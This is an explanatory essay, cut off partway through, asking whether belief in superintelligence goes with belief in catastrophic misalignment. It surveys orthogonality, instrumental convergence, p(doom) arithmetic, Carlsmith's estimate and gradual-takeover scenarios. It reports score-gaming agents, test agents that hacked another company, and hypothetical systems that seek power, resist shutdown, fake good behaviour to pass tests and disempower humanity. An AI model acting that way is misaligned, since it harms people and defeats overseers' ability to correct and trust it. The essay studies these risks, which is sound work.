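# Does belief in superintelligence go with belief in catastrophic AI misalignment?

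## The two beliefs and the four ways of combining them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many people who build AI systems or write about them expect someone to create it, in some cases within a few years. Many people also worry about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and some of them think a misaligned system could wipe out humanity. The same people often hold both beliefs, and public argument about AI tends to treat the two as a single position. In principle, a person can expect superintelligence and think it will go well, or doubt that it will ever exist and still fear what a less capable system might do with the wrong goals and enough access.

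### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a step below superintelligence and means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes, and even careful writers set different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), counts a system as AGI once it reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its threshold for superintelligence is much higher: in a year or less, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

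*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Its definition of superintelligence requires only that a system substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A machine that was far better than any individual scientist but worse than a whole research field would arguably meet MIRI's definition but not DeepMind's, so people who say that superintelligence is coming may mean different things.

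Misaligned AI acts against the intent of its developer or user, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor think the worry about catastrophic misalignment is overblown. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses AI as a tool. Their mild example of misalignment is a boat-racing game in which the AI player learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. In a more serious case from 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes a line from the agents' reasoning log: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

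Misalignment on that scale plainly exists. People disagree about whether it could grow into an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom), and the figures are hard to compare. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50%, assuming someone creates superintelligence. Because of Hubinger's time limit and Irving's assumption, converting one estimate into the other would require knowing more about what each man believes.

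### Three claims inside one worry

Arguments about AI catastrophe usually mix up three claims:

- S: someone will build superintelligence.
- C: if someone builds it by present methods, catastrophe is likely.
- R: misaligned AI is a major risk now, and worth acting on.

S is a forecast about technology with no date, so two people can agree on S and still disagree by a century about when superintelligence will arrive. The capability belief is acceptance of S, in the sense of thinking that superintelligence is possible and that someone will probably build it. The risk belief is that misaligned AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, which is the factual part of R. The rest of R is advice.

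C is a conditional claim, so it doesn't predict that anyone will build superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues come close to stating C exactly when they write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction." A reader could accept this and still think that superintelligence is five hundred years away, or that governments will ban it first.

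S and C together are nearly enough for R, but someone who expects superintelligence in the year 2400 might accept both and still think the money should go to malaria. A person can also hold R without S. Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), wrote in a 2023 post, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, that "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems." His near-term fear was of mediocre AI, unreliable but with access to everything. Others hold S without much of C. In Meta's August 2026 manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence in the next few years and finds it surprising that so much talk from AI developers is "filled with doom."

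A p(doom) figure for superintelligence doesn't distinguish these combinations, because it is the chance that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Someone who is 90% sure of superintelligence and puts the conditional risk at 10% has a p(doom) of 9%. So does someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance but thinks it would be 90% likely to end in catastrophe, even though the two disagree sharply about both probabilities.

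The same arithmetic makes the two beliefs move together even when nobody's view of the danger changes. If the conditional risk stays at 25%, a person who raises their estimate of the chance of superintelligence from 20% to 80% also raises their p(doom) from 5% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all such numbers, arguing that there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model to base them on, and that the estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They have a point about precision, but the multiplication is still a good way to find out where two people disagree.

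### Who holds what

Crossing the capability belief with the risk belief gives four positions.

| | Sees a substantial chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects superintelligence** | Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who expects human extinction if anyone builds it by current methods | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who thinks that spreading it widely will keep people safe |
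| **Doubts it, or withholds judgement** | Gary Marcus in 2023, who feared unreliable AI with too much access to the world | Arvind Narayanan, who rejects the concept of superintelligence and calls catastrophic misalignment speculative |

Yudkowsky, one of the authors of *The Problem*, fits his cell perfectly. The others need some pushing.

Zuckerberg acknowledges some danger. His manifesto has a section on existential risk, and he concedes that a self-improving system could in theory end up with more computing power and intelligence than everyone else combined. His answer is a balance of power among many AI systems. He may also not mean by "superintelligence" what other people mean. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* raised this doubt about an earlier letter of his.

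Less famous people are better examples of believing in superintelligence but not in catastrophic misalignment. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator who expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and says it may already be smarter than any individual human. His p(doom) by 2050 is "literally zero." In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who has argued that something like AGI may already be here and who ranks extinction by AI alongside an alien landing.

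Marcus is the loosest fit. Even in 2023 he did not say superintelligence was impossible, only that large language models had little to do with it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he calls superintelligence "not true yet, though presumably true eventually", which on a strict reading moves him up a row. Much of his fear in 2023 was about misuse of AI by criminals. He also worried about control, and at a conference in December 2025 he complained of large language models that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He is about the closest this cell has to a well-known example, which suggests that few people belong in it, at least among those with a public profile.

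Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They call a risk "speculative" when its true value might be zero and further research can settle whether it is. This is a weaker claim than Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero", but the table doesn't show the difference.

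### Where capability stands

People in all four positions in the table can now accept that AI can do very hard intellectual work. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, working with the company's Claude model. Days later, Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Genewein and colleagues also cite a proof about the breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Yet they judge that current models, though superhuman in many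 respects, are still not general enough to count as AGI, even if AGI only has to match the median human. Because AI's successes are so uneven, people now argue about how general it will become and how far it will surpass humans.

On generality, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are general and argues for AI that specialises and can learn to exceed people at anything important they do. This sounds much like superintelligence reached one skill at a time. On how intelligent AI can become, the psychologist Steven Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that observation and experiment limit what it can know. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary meaning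 of the words, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually pass humans. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, but leave open where diminishing returns would stop progress. The most helpful distinction here is in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, where the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, since a person can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the speed.

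### Two meanings of "independent"

The claims "someone will build superintelligence" and "misaligned AI could well cause a catastrophe" are logically independent, meaning that a person can accept either one and reject the other without self-contradiction. Superintelligence could arrive without causing a catastrophe, and a misaligned system could cause one even if AI stalls well short of superintelligence. The two claims may still be connected, because superintelligence might make catastrophe very likely without guaranteeing it. Much of the philosophical argument, including the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal), is about how likely superintelligence would make catastrophe.

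Two beliefs are statistically independent in a group when knowing that a member holds one of them doesn't help you guess whether she holds the other. Here are two invented groups of 100 people, each with 50 who hold the capability belief and 40 who hold the risk belief.

| | Group with unrelated beliefs | Group with linked beliefs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both beliefs | 20 | 35 |
| Capability belief only | 30 | 15 |
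| Risk belief only | 20 | 5 |
| Neither belief | 30 | 45 |

In the unrelated group, 40% of the people who expect superintelligence hold the risk belief (20 of 50), and so do 40% of those who don't expect it (also 20 of 50). In the linked group, the shares are 70% and 10%, so a person's view of superintelligence is a good predictor of whether they hold the risk belief. The logical relation between the two claims is the same in both groups. The 15 people in the linked group who expect superintelligence without holding the risk belief are in a minority, but they aren't contradicting themselves.

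A link can also appear when nobody connects the two beliefs. Suppose 50 people belong to a community where 80% hold each belief, another 50 belong to one where 20% do, and the beliefs are unrelated inside each community. The first community then has 32 people with both beliefs and the second has 2. In the combined group, 34 of the 50 people who expect superintelligence also fear catastrophe (68%), against 16 of the 50 who don't expect it (32%). A survey of all 100 would find a strong association, due entirely to the difference between the communities.

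### What might tie the beliefs together

There are at least six candidate explanations, and more than one of them could be true at once.

1. Sound inference: a more capable system can do more damage if its goals are wrong, so a person who comes to expect superintelligence may have good reason to worry more.
2. Shared exposure: people may have met both ideas in the same texts, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and absorbed them together.
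3. Selection into jobs: someone who holds both beliefs has an unusually strong reason to go and work on AI safety, so the field fills up with people who hold both.
4. General worldview: a broad picture of how technology changes the world may settle both questions at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, observe that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another.
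5. Group identity: Williams describes many people in AI safety, in the rationalist community (which grew up around online writing about reasoning) and in effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good) as having "coalesced" around imminent superintelligence, and members of a group may pick up its other opinions along with that one.
6. Commercial or political interest: talk of an all-powerful and dangerous technology can bring its makers money and influence, as Marcus argues when he says that venture capitalists put in billions more at every cry of doom, and as O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues of technology leaders who call superintelligence inevitable and present themselves as the only safeguard.

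## Does superintelligence imply catastrophe? The philosophical arguments

If sound inference explains why the two beliefs go together, there should be a decent argument from superintelligence to catastrophe. That argument needs more than Claim S. It also needs some further beliefs about goals, training and control. Some people have accepted superintelligence without expecting catastrophe. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines far beyond human intelligence to end illness and poverty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, when young, wanted to create such machines as fast as possible.

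### Four premises

The usual argument adds four premises to S:

1. Intelligence doesn't fix an agent's goals.
2. Most goals give an agent reason to gain power.
3. Training doesn't reliably instil the goals that developers intend.
4. People can't correct an agent far more capable than they are.

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligent machine could use that skill to pursue a final goal such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. He allows small exceptions. A very simple system has no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire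 to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom notes that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Bostrom and Armstrong give reasons to think a superintelligence could have a bad goal, but they don't show that a real one would.

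The second premise, instrumental convergence, is that agents with different final goals may all need some of the same means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have such tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them, even if their goals looked harmless. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose goal is for paperclips to exist in ten years will probably end up with more of them if it is still running then and still has that goal.

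Giving a superintelligence a modest goal doesn't obviously prevent catastrophe. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain of the total each time. It would keep counting forever if using resources had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the argument its best-known recent form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. It says a superintelligence might care about ten thousand strange things, and keeping humans alive and free would not be the best way to get any of them.

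The premise about training is meant to explain why a superintelligence would care about strange things. Developers reward behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can infer little from that behaviour about what the system will pursue once it is much more powerful. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of their book, summarises their analogy with evolution: nobody who knew only that natural selection had shaped human beings would have predicted a taste for sucralose or for sex with contraception.

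If developers could reliably give an AI good goals, it wouldn't matter much that bad ones were possible, and a machine that sought power would seek it for ends that people shared. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that writers defend orthogonality only as a possibility and then use it as though they had shown that hostile AI was likely. That is a fair complaint against anyone who relies on orthogonality alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to how training works, but that is an empirical claim about present methods, which philosophy can't settle. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises the doubt that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book but still call it the nearest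 thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

The last premise concerns whether people could correct a misaligned AI after it goes wrong, as they usually do with dangerous technology. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) explains why that might not work. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goals would work against the people who wanted to stop it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also thought AI would probably go from roughly human level to superintelligence within months or even hours, too fast for rivals to catch up, so a single system could end up making the world's decisions.

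Parts of this argument apply to systems short of superintelligence. Orthogonality covers agents at almost any level, and the boat-racing program that kept circling to collect points shows that training can instil the wrong goal in a system with hardly any intelligence. Convergence requires an agent that can plan and understands its situation, but the agent need not outperform every human. Bostrom's more alarming version, in which an agent acquires resources without limit, requires more than that. He says that an agent without mature technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that equally powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. Superior intelligence matters most to whether people can correct a system, because they can normally switch off a weak one. Even so, many weaker systems might together resist correction when none could alone, or people might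 lose control gradually.

### Putting probabilities on the argument

The p(doom) multiplication used earlier counted only catastrophes that superintelligence causes. The full formula, with "catastrophe" meaning an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by some fixed date, is:

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe given S) + P(not S) × P(catastrophe given not S)

Here are four invented people, each with a view about the year 2100.

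| | P(S) | P(catastrophe given S) | P(catastrophe given not S) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 90% | 80% | 5% | 72.5% |
| Ben | 90% | 5% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Chloe | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14.0% |
| Dan | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |

Chloe's total, for example, is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. She doubts that anyone will build superintelligence, yet she is three times as worried as Ben, who is nearly sure that someone will. Most of her worry, 0.09 of the 0.14, comes from futures without superintelligence.

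The formula also gives the effect of a change of mind about S. Rearranged, it becomes:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given not S) + P(S) × [P(catastrophe given S) − P(catastrophe given not S)]

The amount in square brackets is the extra danger that superintelligence brings. For Ana it is 75 percentage points, so if she became ten points more confident of S, her p(doom) would rise by 7.5 points. For Ben it is four points, so the same change would raise his p(doom) by only 0.4 points. For someone who thought the two conditional risks were equal, it would not change p(doom) at all, and for someone who thought superintelligence reduced the danger, it would lower it. So believing that superintelligence is coming supports believing in a high risk of catastrophe only as strongly as a person's reasons for thinking the extra danger is large.

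### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful early attempt to quantify the argument. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Building advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65.0% |
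| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52.0% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
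| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's headline figure was about 5%. The systems in the first row have to make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A machine that beat everyone alive at hacking and persuasion but was hopeless at physics could qualify without being superintelligent. The 5% therefore belongs partly to each half of the formula, because it covers futures both with and without superintelligence.

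In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first step, that powerful AI is coming, a probability of 65%. After what AI did in mathematics and computer security in 2026, most readers would probably go higher. But making that step certain and leaving everything else unchanged raises the product only to 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 7.9%. Leaving it at 65% and making the alignment step certain instead gives 12.8%. On Carlsmith's numbers, then, becoming certain that alignment is hard raises the probability of catastrophe more than becoming certain that powerful AI is coming.

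The 7.9% isn't Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe given superintelligence, because the first step requires much less than superintelligence. The later steps would presumably be more likely with a much more capable system, and Carlsmith says that assuming sufficiently advanced systems would raise his figures. He also warns that people who multiply many conditional probabilities may not fully imagine the earlier steps having come true, which makes the steps look less connected than they are. Because catastrophe could also happen without one of the six steps, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

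In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The instability doesn't seem to have surprised him. His estimate had ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for the six steps to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also said that the people he talked to most about the subject were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, as he was himself. This makes his report, the best-known numerical version of the argument, slightly awkward evidence that sound inference explains why the two beliefs go together, since he suspected that the people around him had influenced his numbers.

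### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument from superintelligence to catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict superintelligence, they mean general intelligence of the human kind, but much more of it, whereas when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but object that the two can't be combined because they use the word differently.

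They consider whether either sense could do both jobs. A purely instrumental chess program has no information about anything outside its 64 squares, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it must reason about the world outside the game and recognise, say, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a program that could do this couldn't also consider whether winning at chess is worth the trouble. People can do so. For example, an adult playing a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and lose on purpose.

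Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can certainly ask the question, but it will judge the answer by the goal it already has. Suppose something prompts a paperclip-maximising AI to consider caring about ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips, so it will ask which of the two goals leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be its current goal. Häggström allows exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy all the paperclips it could find unless the machine changed its goal, and promised a huge number of paperclips if it did, the machine would change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

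Häggström has the stronger case, at least on whether the argument is valid. A machine could, without contradiction, have every intellectual ability that people have, including moral reasoning, and use all of it to pursue one odd goal. But his reply assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, and he concedes that this makes part of his reasoning a bit circular. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, finds the same assumption in Bostrom's answer to critics of orthogonality, which appeals to the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming. People don't obviously have goals like that, and AI systems trained on human writing may not either.

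Müller and Cannon attack C. They grant that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and even that it would be out of human control. They also think that highly capable, purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so a reader they persuade might still hold a modest form of R.

### Moral convergence

Müller and Cannon's objection reflects an older, more hopeful idea that a mind much wiser than ours would work out what is right and do it. If so, the wisdom of a superintelligence would make catastrophe less likely.

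Häggström says this hope depends on three claims: there are objective moral facts (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Bostrom adds that even if there were moral facts that moved anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to play a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. As the program is made more intelligent, it gets better at losing rather than starting to try to win because winning is objectively better.

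Even a machine with correct values might harm humans. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have reason to convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which the machine gets nearly all of the accessible universe and humanity keeps the Milky Way.

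None of this shows that convergence is false. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that orthogonality is a thesis about what is possible in principle, so most minds people are likely to build might still end up with similar goals. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, considers a middle case in which a machine's goals drift towards one of several stable end points, and developers have to start it off near a good one.

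The right response is probably to assign convergence some probability and adjust the risk estimate accordingly. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe given superintelligence at 50%, then decides there is a 20% chance that any superintelligence would find and follow values that protect people. They should lower their estimate to 40%, which is a real reduction but still a high risk. Häggström, who is sceptical of convergence, put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years at around 10%.

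Moral convergence is an objection to C but not to S. Someone confident of moral convergence would think a less intelligent AI with bad goals more dangerous than a superintelligent one, which would have abandoned those goals. For that person, the extra danger in the formula would be negative, so they should worry less on hearing that superintelligence is near.

### How strong is the pull towards power?

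Gallow grants orthogonality and tests instrumental convergence with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He models those desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes Sia likes better. He then draws one of these functions at random and asks which choices it would make rational. If the convergence thesis is right, choices that serve goals such as survival and gaining resources should be rational more often than chance would predict.

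Different desires mostly don't favour the same acts. In any one-off decision between two acts with different expected results, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. But Gallow finds three biases in Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, as Bostrom said. And it leans towards choices that leave more choices open later.

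A simple game shows where the last bias comes from. Each day Sia can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If Sia's desires are random, Sia is as likely to prefer today's prize to any particular later prize as the reverse. But Sia takes today's prize only if Sia prefers it to every later one. With ten prizes, including today's, the chance of that is one in ten, so Sia will usually wait.

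Gallow argues that the bias towards choices that leave more choices later is not a preference for power or survival, though it may sound like one. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette after which, if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leaves more choices later, so the bias favours it, all else being equal. He also points out that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but a bet on either would probably lose. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence probably leads to catastrophe.

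Gallow's more practical criticism is that Bostrom's reasoning leaves a gap between the claim that certain things would help an agent and the claim that the agent will therefore pursue them. More money may help almost anyone get what they want, but most people don't set out to become billionaires because the effort and the risk of failure aren't worth it to them. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

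An obvious objection is that random desires in abstract decisions are an odd guide to machines that people train and then release into a world where money and computing power help with nearly everything. A superintelligence might also get such things so easily that the billionaire's excuse would not apply. Gallow anticipates this second point. He says that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, and that anyone who believes in orthogonality shouldn't claim to know what Sia wants. That works for drawbacks such as boredom or lost leisure, but less well for the risk of failure, which surely falls as ability rises, whatever the goal. In an online exchange about a draft, Gallow said that two of the biases he describes conflict over power-seeking plans. There are more such plans, which favours them, but they are less predictable, which counts against them. He had "no idea" which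 bias would be stronger in the case under discussion. That is more a reason to doubt convergence than a refutation of it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position that seems about right. There is some truth in the claim that agents converge on seeking power, but it may not predict much, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This fits Bostrom's remark that his strongest conclusions hold for an agent without rivals. Almost anything such an agent might want becomes easier once nobody can interfere.

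Gallow's objection therefore targets C, and it most weakens arguments about machines of ordinary ability. The case for convergence gets stronger as a machine comes closer to being able to take over. So someone who comes to expect vastly superhuman AI has a good reason, and not only a social one, to become more worried.

### Rapid self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that once AI systems can improve themselves, each improvement will make the next one easier, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that AI may get close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow so quickly.

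Bostrom modelled that growth with a simple equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows is optimisation power (the effort and skill going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If the AI does the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, the pattern of growth depends on whether improvement gets harder or easier as it goes on. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. On Bostrom's figures for this case, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times greater before month 18, and becomes infinite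 at month 18. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

Thorstad thinks AI gets harder to improve as it advances. American regulators, for example, approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors also fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling chip capacity by spending far more on labour and equipment. Bostrom had assumed roughly constant effort when he cited chips as evidence of falling recalcitrance, or difficulty of improvement. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, physical limits and the small gains in intelligence from faster hardware. He warns against extending growth curves, citing a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population reached infinity in 2026.

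However, the chip figures can also be read the other way. Capacity kept doubling for decades, even though each doubling was harder than the last, because research effort grew to match. AI that can do research adds to that effort. If effort grows faster than difficulty, progress can still speed up without becoming the explosion in Bostrom's model. Thorstad therefore has a good case against explosive growth, but a weaker one against growth that is much faster than institutions are used to.

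Thorstad's objection partly weakens the case for both S and C. S would still be true if superintelligence took fifty years to arrive, but his objection makes a sudden arrival less plausible. A sudden arrival is one of Bostrom's main reasons for C, since a slow rise would give rivals time to compete and everyone else time to notice. Thorstad argues that a slow rise also makes it harder to justify acting now rather than leaving the problem to later, richer generations.

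Carlsmith's argument does not rely on an intelligence explosion, and he had already considered slower progress. He expects early failures to act as warnings, and he mentions nuclear accidents, after which countries such as the United States built less nuclear power. But slower progress might not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Safer systems may cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage, and a system with long-range goals might behave well for years because seizing power was not yet worth the risk of getting caught. Thorstad answers that Carlsmith hasn't shown in nearly enough detail how hacking, money and influence would add up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He argues that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the step to permanent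 disempowerment a probability of 40%, which suggests that he saw the difficulty.

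## Misalignment catastrophes that do not need superintelligence

Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth, and thinks AI will never far surpass human intelligence, could still think that AI with the wrong goals might ruin humanity's future. In terms of the probability formula, that person sees a substantial chance of catastrophe even without superintelligence. Since about 2019, several researchers have described how such a catastrophe could happen. In their scenarios, people hand over more and more work to many AI systems, rather than being outwitted by a single one, and eventually find that they can't take the work back.

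### Getting what can be measured

It is fairly easy to learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to measure success. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bases the first scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019) on this difference. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it helps people much more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't.

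People therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. A company's system maximises profit as a proxy for serving customers, and a police force's system reduces complaints and reported crime as a proxy for safety. The proxies work well enough at first. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise the score without serving its purpose. The company's system increases profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and the police force's system lowers reported crime by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

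People notice some of this and correct the proxies, which, like the boat-racing program's score, don't fully capture what people want. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for humans to repair unaided, so they use AI for the repairs, and that AI also needs a measurable goal. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because many people would be getting richer and any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

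Christiano's second scenario adds AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that wanted influence would have good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It's a worry that many goals make influence useful, but training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to fake good behaviour. Testing for good behaviour could backfire by favouring the systems that were best at passing tests. During a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, many influence-seeking systems might stop cooperating at once, and people who depended on them might be unable to recover.

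### Companies that nobody controls

Christiano's first scenario depends mainly on bad goals. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts more of the blame on competition. His main story goes like this:

1. Companies adopt software that analyses their finances, messages and working relationships and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
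2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the others automate too.
3. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. They come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Most of them replace all their workers, with very generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and the low prices make it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm.
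5. People finally realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

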